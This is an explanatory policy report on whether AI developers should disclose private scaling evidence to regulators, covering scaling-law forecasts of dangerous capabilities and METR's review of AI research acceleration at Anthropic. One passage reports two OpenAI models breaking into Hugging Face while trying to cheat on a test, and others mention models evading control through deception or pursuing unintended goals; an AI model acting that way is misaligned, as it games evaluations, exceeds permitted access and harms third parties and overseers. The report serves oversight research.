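# Should AI Developers Have to Disclose Their Private Scaling Evidence to Regulators?

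## What scaling evidence is and what disclosing it could mean

Scaling evidence consists of an AI developer's internal results on how a model's performance changes with computing power, data or training method, and the forecasts the developer draws from them. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produce it because large training runs are expensive and they want to predict the results before paying for them. They keep most of it private. Some of it bears on public safety, because it can indicate that a future model will be able to help with a weapon or break into computer systems. Legislators and researchers disagree about whether developers should have to register such results with a regulator or hand them over.

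The question of disclosure arises because developers can often see a capability coming before outsiders can. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that people in his position "could see clearly where the exponential was going", though not what shape its effects would take, while those who looked only at the models of the day saw something closer to a consumer app. By 2025 the companies were warning of particular dangers. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI thought their models were close to helping non-experts make biological weapons, and Google thought its Gemini model might reach a critical level for cyberattacks within months. Outsiders had little evidence with which to check these warnings. One analyst quoted by Transformer reviewed the biological tests that OpenAI had published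 for its o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk.

Early knowledge matters more for AI than for most products because some of the danger begins before a model is on sale. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, warns that thieves may copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), that employees may misuse the model in secret, and that the model may pursue goals its makers never intended while it works inside the company. Because weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, METR asked developers to forecast what future models will be able to do and to avoid building any that their safeguards could not handle.

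### Compute, scaling laws and dangerous capabilities

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its weights so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). By a common rule of thumb, it is about six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

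Developers score the predictions with a number called the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to results from smaller models, that predicts how a larger one will perform. A typical form is

L = E + a × C⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and a and b constants that the developer estimates from small runs. Suppose three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, come out at 1.00, 0.89 and 0.79 above the floor. Each tenfold increase has multiplied the remaining loss by about 0.89. If the pattern holds, a model with a thousand times the compute of the largest of them will land three steps further along, at about 0.56. The developer has a prediction for the big run at a small fraction of its price.

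A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*: letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, catastrophic hacking, and evading human control through deception. They acknowledged that it is unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous". The ability to automate AI research should also count, because it could bring the other abilities sooner than anyone has prepared for. A loss of 0.56 doesn't show whether a model has any of these abilities, because loss is an average over all sorts of text. Inferring a particular skill from loss requires further evidence, which varies in accuracy.

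### The kinds of scaling evidence

Developers hold at least six kinds.

- Loss against compute, as in the example above. The developer trains a series of small models, fits the curve and extends it to the planned run.
- Test scores of small models and of intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. A developer might set the same hacking exercises to models of four sizes, then to the large model when its training is a quarter and half complete, and look at whether the scores are climbing.
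- Returns to reinforcement learning and to computing time at use. In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success; the developer records how much scores rise with each doubling of the compute spent this way. A similar curve shows how much better a finished model does when it may work for longer on each problem.
- Gains in training efficiency. A new method might reach the old loss with a third of the compute, so that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP does the work of 3 × 10²⁵. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* offers a rough guess that better methods account for 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, with more compute and data supplying the rest.
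- Forecasts for the next model, such as its expected score on a test of biological knowledge and the month in which it should reach it.
- Measures of AI research acceleration, the speeding up of AI development by AI systems that do part of the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions three that lay behind an Anthropic report of February 2026: tests of models on AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of a speed-up, and a survey of how staff used the models.

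At least one company, Anthropic, has records of nearly all of these. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR, which examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and saw figures on reinforcement learning and training compute, scores of unreleased models, analyses of the speed-up from AI and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, also points out that when the unreleased models are charted with the public ones, Anthropic's progress does not fit the pattern of one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. A reader who saw only the public models could argue that it does.

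### What an overseer needs and what a rival could use

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and the small-model danger tests that support them, are probably the most useful material for an overseer. They bear directly on decisions about safeguards, security and warnings to people who defend against attacks. They also give competitors relatively little, since a competitor could learn that a model will soon pass some biological threshold without learning how to build it. Measures of AI research acceleration are nearly as useful, because the acceleration affects how much time a government has to act.

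Information about gains in training efficiency, by contrast, is more useful to a rival than to an overseer. A rival who copies a method that halves the compute needed can do a run twice the size with the same compute. The overseer mainly needs to know how large the gain is, to judge how far a legal threshold in FLOP now understates what a model can do, and often doesn't need the method itself. Loss curves and reinforcement learning results fall in between. They can show a competitor which use of compute improves a model most, without having to run the experiments itself, while an overseer wants them mostly to check that a forecast is supported by evidence.

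Evidence that is useful for judging safety is hard to separate from sensitive information. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a sudden improvement in Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes the company's explanation that the gains came from human research and not from AI assistance. The explanation matters for safety because the alternative was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic called its knowledge of the research "the most direct piece of evidence we have" but also the piece it could least substantiate in public, because the details would be sensitive. The same problem arose on a larger scale in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate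 other AI developers". Both examples come from one company, but they count against any rule that assumes safety information and commercial information are separate.

### Four acts that go by the name of disclosure

Registration means recording with an outside body, before the result is known, that a study or training run will take place and what it will measure. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could file before a major run, including the dates, the expected compute, a description of the data, the expected capability and whether that capability comes near a risk threshold. An official can check the entries against one another. If a company registers 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model of 100 billion weights but only one trillion tokens, nine tenths of the compute is unaccounted for and the official can ask why. Afterwards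 the official can compare the plan with what the company did. Belfield's list concerns large training runs, but much scaling evidence comes from the small experiments that precede them, so a register that left those out would miss the stage at which a developer first learns of a capability.

Confidential disclosure means giving the evidence itself to a regulator that must keep it secret. An exchange of letters in December 2026 shows how easily people confuse this with publication. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, had asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December because the material could accelerate other developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish the material did not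 rule out sharing it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. White's reason applies more strongly to publication, because it applies to a confidential copy only if the committee might leak it.

Inspection on the developer's premises lets outsiders read the evidence with fewer copies leaving the building. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". METR's earlier review was narrower and did not include unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes writing embedded evaluators into legislation. How much inspection achieves depends on what the inspectors are allowed to say afterwards. In the autumn review, Anthropic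 could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts.

Publication makes the evidence available to everyone. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for this approach. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that the field lacks concrete evidence that many scientists can examine. If an evaluator gives only a private verdict, outsiders also cannot judge the evaluator. Publication does not have to be immediate. METR's 2025 essay compares it to the handling of a newly found software flaw, which a responsible finder does not announce on the day of discovery.

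### Who would receive it

The uses of a disclosed document depend on who receives it. A regulator can demand more information and, if the law allows, punish a false answer. A government testing institute has technical staff but may lack those powers. A minister told MPs in a written answer that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before their release (UK Parliament's *USA*, 2026). It relies on good relations with developers to do so. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

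A contracted reviewer sees only what the contract permits. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says they have given it access and free use of their models. Its work depends on this arrangement, which a company can decline to continue. Other developers could use evidence about each other's safety methods, but Cotra reports that private sharing between competitors is very hard, socially and legally. Belfield adds that giving commercial information to a select group of competitors can raise problems under competition law, but that giving it to a government or the public should not. Public disclosure would reach independent scientists, who have no stake in how fast a company moves, but also hostile governments.

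Byrne's committee fits none of these descriptions, since it is part of a legislature outside the developer's home country. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to share fuller information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, but the commitments do not specify what a foreign parliament may see.

### What evidence can settle

How much commercial harm to accept for a given reduction in risk is a judgement that no study will settle. Other parts of the question are factual, including whether scaling evidence predicts anything. Researchers can test this by comparing forecasts from small models with what the larger models did. If the forecasts fail for the capabilities that matter, a duty to file them would burden developers and might give officials false comfort.

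The value of mandatory disclosure also depends on whether developers report their results selectively. If they publish alarming findings as readily as reassuring ones, requiring disclosure adds little. To check, a researcher would need to compare the published experiments with a full list of those conducted, and no such public list exists for AI.

A disclosure requirement could also change how developers behave. A developer that must report a worrying result might delay a model or strengthen its security, or it might stop running the experiments that produce such results. Belfield expects the paperwork to cost little compared with a training run, because companies already hold the information. It is harder to estimate how much disclosure would help rivals and how likely leaks would be.

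Drug regulation is the main comparison because medicine has the best measurements of selective reporting and changes in conduct. A drug's sponsor, the company or body that runs the trials and is responsible for them, tests its own product, sees the results first and gains if only the favourable ones are published. An AI developer is in much the same position. In medicine, however, regulators have received confidential trial data for decades, and public registries list trials from their start, so researchers have been able to count what was missing from journals and check whether new rules changed it.

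The largest difference is that a company cannot sell a new drug without approval, whereas developers can release most AI models without asking anyone. A drug sponsor hands over its data because the sale depends on it. Under a rule that required only disclosure, an AI developer's only reasons to be thorough would be the rule and the penalty for breaking it. Even compulsory testing would not necessarily make release depend on approval. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which a US government centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

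"Most" is a necessary qualification, at least in the United States. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of the most advanced models on criteria it had not specified. Unlike a drug sponsor, a developer whose model is held back on unspecified criteria does not know in broad terms what data the government will want to see.

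## Scaling experiments: how well small training runs predict dangerous capabilities

Developers can predict a large model's loss quite accurately from small models. Its capabilities are harder to predict, and dangerous ones are among the hardest because small models tend to fail the relevant tests completely.

### Predicting the loss

The formula in the previous section treated compute as a single quantity. The standard version separates the size of the model from the amount of text it learns from:

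L = E + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

L and E are the loss and its floor, as before, while N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The term a/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having too few weights, and b/Dᵝ is the extra loss from having too few training tokens. Developers estimate a, b, α and β from small runs. A larger exponent makes its term shrink faster as N or D grows. With α at 0.3, for example, ten times as many weights halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

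Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of text, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between more weights and more text. The curve for compute alone assumes the best split at every budget. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) proved this for a formula of the same shape in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. Developers often train a smaller model for longer than the best split would suggest, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. An official who knows only the compute of such a model will expect a lower loss than it reaches.

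Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute grow. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recommended balance between model size and data, finding that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described forecasts of some aspects of the model's performance, based on training runs that used at most a thousandth of its compute, but readers saw those forecasts only after the model existed.

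Marin, a project that builds language models in the open, ran a cleaner test in 2026. It registered a forecast of the final loss of its largest Delphi model in advance, using 300 times less compute than the model would need. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the smaller models in the series, the forecast was off by less than 0.2 per cent. The large run took 10²³ FLOP, far less than the leading companies use, but the test shows that a developer can register a very accurate forecast before the result is known.

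The error margins that developers attach to such forecasts deserve less trust. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95 per cent intervals contained the true values only 61 per cent of the time when the forecast went beyond the range of the fitted models.

### From loss to success on a task

A loss forecast is of little use to a regulator until the developer converts it into a success rate on some task. Developers usually do this by fitting a second curve, often S-shaped, that links loss to test scores, and then reading off the score at the predicted loss. Most of the error comes from this step, because skills improve at different rates.

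Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

Small choices by the experimenter also mattered, such as which text to measure loss on. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web pages, the training data that had looked better for one question-answering task looked worse. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and found that at least three showed different trends in the two studies.

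The 39 per cent figure comes from ordinary tests of language and knowledge, and it is based on how well a simple curve fitted the scores, not on how far predictions missed. It is therefore not the chance that a forecast of hacking skill is right. A regulator can conclude from the result that a developer should show that scores on a particular test scale smoothly before relying on the curve.

Researchers use "emergence" to mean a sudden rise in performance after a long flat stretch. Part of this rise comes from how evaluators score tests. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 50 per cent of the time, the whole attack works about 0.1 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per step it works about 3 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent about 35 per cent. Recording only completed attacks therefore shows a sudden rise, even though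 scoring each step separately would show steady improvement. But Lourie and colleagues cite work in which some breakthroughs persisted under finer scoring.

Marin had this problem with Delphi. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, the models scored near chance, although the probability they gave to correct answers improved smoothly. So Marin fitted its curve to the probabilities, then converted them into scores.

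Another solution is to make the test easier by varying amounts. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave small models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had the solution influence their answers. They then fitted one curve to the scores, using both compute and the amount of help, and used it to forecast how a large model would score without help. On a set of school maths problems, the largest Delphi model scored 25.9 per cent. An ordinary curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. With help from the stronger model, the forecast based on models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP was within 3 points of the actual score.

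Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only the original small run at each budget, without repeats, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method requires a correct solution to every problem, and they haven't tried it on dangerous capabilities. They suggest that in longer tasks a hint could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish. For a hacking test, that would mean starting the model partway through an attack.

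### How early a forecast becomes useful

Regulators get less warning if reliable forecasts require small runs that use nearly as much compute as the large one. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how close the runs must be, using maths problems and Pythia, a public family of eight models. They fitted curves to the models trained with less compute and predicted the success rate of the one trained with the most, about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The forecasts became reliable once the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of that compute.

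At a distance of two orders of magnitude in compute, the error settled at about 10 per cent of the logarithm of the success rate. For a true rate of 10 per cent, that means a forecast between about 8 and 13 per cent. But forecasts can still fail at that distance or less. On Delphi, the ordinary curve missed by 12 points from only a tenth of the target's compute, because nearly all the smaller models had scored close to zero.

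Developers can also forecast while the large run is under way. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict a model's later scores from the first fifth of its training. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true later loss. The network's 80 per cent ranges contained the result 77.6 per cent of the time, so its stated uncertainty was about right. The formula did roughly four times worse on unfamiliar model families than on repeat runs of familiar ones. A regulator should therefore be wary of applying one company's curve to another's model.

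Some dangers depend more on how many people use a model than on its size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, examines dangerous answers that are too rare to appear in ordinary testing. The researchers estimated the probability of a dangerous answer to each question, then extended the pattern among the highest probabilities to a much larger number of questions. From 900 questions they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but simply counting dangerous answers in the smaller set might have found none. The method forecasts the risk from heavier use of an existing model and can't predict how a larger model will behave.

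### A hacking test, worked through

Suppose a developer gives the same hacking exercises to three models of similar design, trained with different amounts of compute. The models solve 2 per cent of the exercises at 10²³ FLOP, 6 per cent at 10²⁴ and 17 per cent at 10²⁵.

A straight line through percentages would eventually pass 100, so analysts convert each one to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. For 17 per cent this is ln(0.17/0.83), or −1.59. The three values, −3.89, −2.75 and −1.59, lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 1.15 per tenfold increase in compute. Extending the line and converting back to percentages gives the forecasts below. The ranges come from raising and lowering the slope by 0.3 while pivoting the line at the middle run.

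| Compute (FLOP) | Log-odds | Forecast success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | −0.44 | 39% | 26 to 54% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.72 | 67% | 45 to 83% |

Luck in the small runs also affects the forecasts. If the test has 100 exercises, the smallest model solved two. If it had solved one more by luck, the forecasts would have fallen to about 33 per cent at 10²⁶ FLOP and 56 per cent at 10²⁷.

A regulator could still make good use of these figures. Before the 10²⁶ run begins, it could ask the developer to protect the weights as if the model will solve half the exercises, since 50 per cent lies inside the range. It could also ask for a test partway through training and warn people who defend computer networks.

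The regulator could not tell from the forecast whether the model would finish above or below 50 per cent, so a ban triggered by a forecast at that level would depend largely on chance. It also could not estimate the number of successful attacks from a score of 39 per cent on the exercises, because real networks have defenders and the exercises may not. If the finished model solves 70 per cent of the exercises, well above the forecast range, the regulator has grounds to ask what changed besides compute.

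### What breaks a curve

A scaling law holds for one way of building and testing models, and developers keep changing both. One thing they change is post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant or agent. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used scores from thousands of models to estimate the highest score a post-trained model could reach at each level of compute. Raw models scored close to this estimated limit on tests that depend on knowledge, but well below it on maths and following instructions.

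The limit can also change over time. On four of the six tests, a curve fitted to one period's models remained accurate for the next period, with the share of newer models above it within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In maths, newer models kept beating the old curve at the same compute. Zhang and colleagues compared models of similar compute across time, so they didn't test extrapolation to larger runs, but their results are relevant to legal thresholds set in FLOP. Hacking involves long chains of reasoning, so it seems likely to improve more like maths than like factual knowledge. If it does, a threshold that is right one year will be too high the next.

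New training methods have the same effect. In the hacking example, tripling training efficiency would raise the forecast for the 10²⁶ run from 39 to 53 per cent without changing the compute that the developer reports.

A model's capabilities also depend on its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, edit files and try again after a failure. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold, and it solved about 33 per cent of a set of real programming problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62 per cent. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) suggests that scaffolds also contribute substantially to hacking ability, including for a model whose weights anyone can download. A developer that tests with a weak scaffold can therefore report a curve that is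 accurate for that scaffold but far below what an attacker could achieve with a better one.

Giving a finished model more computing time has a more limited effect. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* presents data in which extra computing time raises scores only up to a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at any given amount of computing time.

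Forecasters without access to a developer's compute figures often extend trends by date, which is risky if the growth of compute slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect that under OpenAI's projection of its compute, models will complete month-long software tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the trend by date suggests. Their model assumes that better methods come from spending more on compute and that software alone cannot produce runaway progress. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic makes this assumption less secure. A regulator with the developer's compute plans could at least see whether to extend the trend by date or by compute.

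### How public forecasts have turned out

AI models' hacking ability has improved faster than published trends predicted. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

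Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends substantially. AISI had not offered its curve as a prediction, but a government that planned around it would have underestimated both models. The measurements were also low because AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare them over time. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks, and thinks performance would still improve beyond that. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulation that no model had completed before.

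Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) shows that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored far above the trend for earlier models on a separate index of hacking ability. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Epoch AI argues that tests had already indicated that current models could carry out such an attack. Direct testing thus gave a warning that the earlier trend would not have given, but only once the models existed.

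Forecasts in biology have been wrong in both directions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters in which the median respondent thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model could already match such a team.

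Forecasters erred in the other direction, overestimating AI's effect, when researchers moved from written questions to a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted virus-related lab work. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of those with AI help would complete three core tasks. Only 5.2 per cent did, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The virologists were the least accurate forecasters, with a median forecast of 40 per cent. Even a perfect forecast of the written test would therefore have misled a regulator about performance in the laboratory. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, so it doesn't settle what later ones can do.

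There is less evidence on research ability. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews, in August, ten forecasts its author made in January. The author judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. The author had given AI about a 20 per cent chance of writing a publishable paper from scratch in 2026, and by August considered that AI had done so in spirit. Progress on video and on event planning was roughly as predicted.

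None of these forecasters worked from a developer's unpublished small training runs. Their errors show how accurate governments can expect forecasts from public trends and expert opinion to be, but not how well companies forecast in private. Outsiders know of isolated successes such as GPT-4 and Delphi, but cannot tell how many private forecasts failed.

### Are unreliable forecasts worth filing?

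A sceptic could argue that filing such poor forecasts would do more harm than good. Officials may relax when they see a flat curve just before a jump, or respond to a steep curve by demanding expensive precautions against a danger that never arrives. The developer also chooses the test, the text sample and the formula, and the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found show how much freedom this gives it to produce the answer it wants.

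These are good reasons not to rely on a single number, but they matter less if the developer also files the scores behind the curve, a margin of error and its record of earlier forecasts. A regulator can correct for a consistent error. If a company's last six forecasts of hacking scores were each about 10 points too low, an official can add 10 points to the seventh. Similarly, when AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, that was a reason to prepare for an even shorter one.

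To judge the curve, the official would also need the weights and tokens of each run, the number of exercises, the scaffold and the token limit. Pimpale and colleagues made predictions that others can check. For January 2026, they predicted scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, of 55 per cent with a simple scaffold and 66 per cent with stronger ones. A record of such forecasts is useful only if the developer files each one before it knows the result, since it could otherwise leave out the failures.

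Without the filings, officials would have to rely on outside forecasts, which have a mixed record. In a large forecasting tournament, domain experts gave probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the scores that AI later achieved on three standard tests, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. More recent forecasts have done better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the combined forecasts for 2025 as about right on standard tests. In backtests by Pimpale and colleagues, release dates predicted the scores of leading public models slightly better than training compute did. Private evidence will therefore add most where it covers things the public can't see, such as tests for dangerous capabilities on a series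 of small models built in the same way.

If every small model scores zero on a test, there is no trend to extend to the large model unless the developer also has scores for separate steps of the task, the probabilities the models gave to correct answers, or results with hints. Without these, an official should treat the filing as no evidence either way about the capability, and ask the developer to repeat the test on the first checkpoints of the large run.

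Filing scaling evidence also can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test, though general scores may give some warning. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites AISI's suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a sharp rise in scores for those broader abilities would be a reason to run hacking tests early, even if the developer isn't building a model for hacking.

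## Inside AI companies: what outside reviewers saw and the public did not

Few outsiders have read any private scaling evidence, so few can judge how much it matters. METR's staff have read some, mostly at Anthropic. In one of their 2026 reviews, the private text of a company document gave a different impression from the public text on a point relevant to a safety threshold. In another, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

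### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its largest review, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

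*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models and the dates when models became available to most of its employees. These dates let an analyst place models that never went on sale on the same timeline as the public ones. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It worked from the company's records and from what staff said.

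Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### The estimate of a doubling

METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's chart, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

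The interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the effect of the analyst's choices. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

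| Analysis | Rate compared with before | Months to match a year of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 6 (8 to 4) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11 to 4 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 | 9 |
| dprkay, with a one-off jump at the Mythos models | 1.63 | 7 |

Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from Anthropic's previous figure of about 1.7 to 1.9. That change is small and well inside the interval. The unreleased models mattered more as evidence against a single jump. dprkay accepts that METR had ruled out a jump alone, but finds that a jump followed by a more modest acceleration also fits well.

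Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. METR based this judgement on private evidence as well as the index.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

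An estimate based on staff impressions would have been far higher. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by as much, since a researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and the experiments may all fail.

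One outside critic thinks the acceleration may have little to do with AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024 and still in use, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025, so it may have received the same gain a year later. This would also help explain the lower figure of 1.4, since OpenAI's faster pace was already part of the baseline. Test scores alone can't separate the two explanations, but Anthropic's records of what each training change contributed might.

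### What Anthropic removed

METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most important, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa quotes, defended the redactions with the same argument.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It could report the index scores, the polls and much of what staff had said. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains in training efficiency) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Several of these are scaling evidence in the strict sense, and they concern the future more than the past. Readers of the public text can therefore form a view of how fast Anthropic has been improving, but they have much less evidence about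 whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz lists as one of METR's central conclusions that it had observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The redactions do not seem to hide a disagreement about the result. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, told the Commons committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The full text would not have ended the argument either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A regulator might therefore not learn the answer just by obtaining the redacted evidence. The ambiguity is also a reason to have more than one group review the evidence, since the public now depends on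 how a single team interpreted it.

### Two versions of the August risk report

A risk report is a developer's own written assessment of the dangers of its models, often with a private and a public version. Anthropic's August 2026 report described the situation as of 15 July. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two.

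METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa recounts that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private text implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the figure as roughly two rather than less than two.

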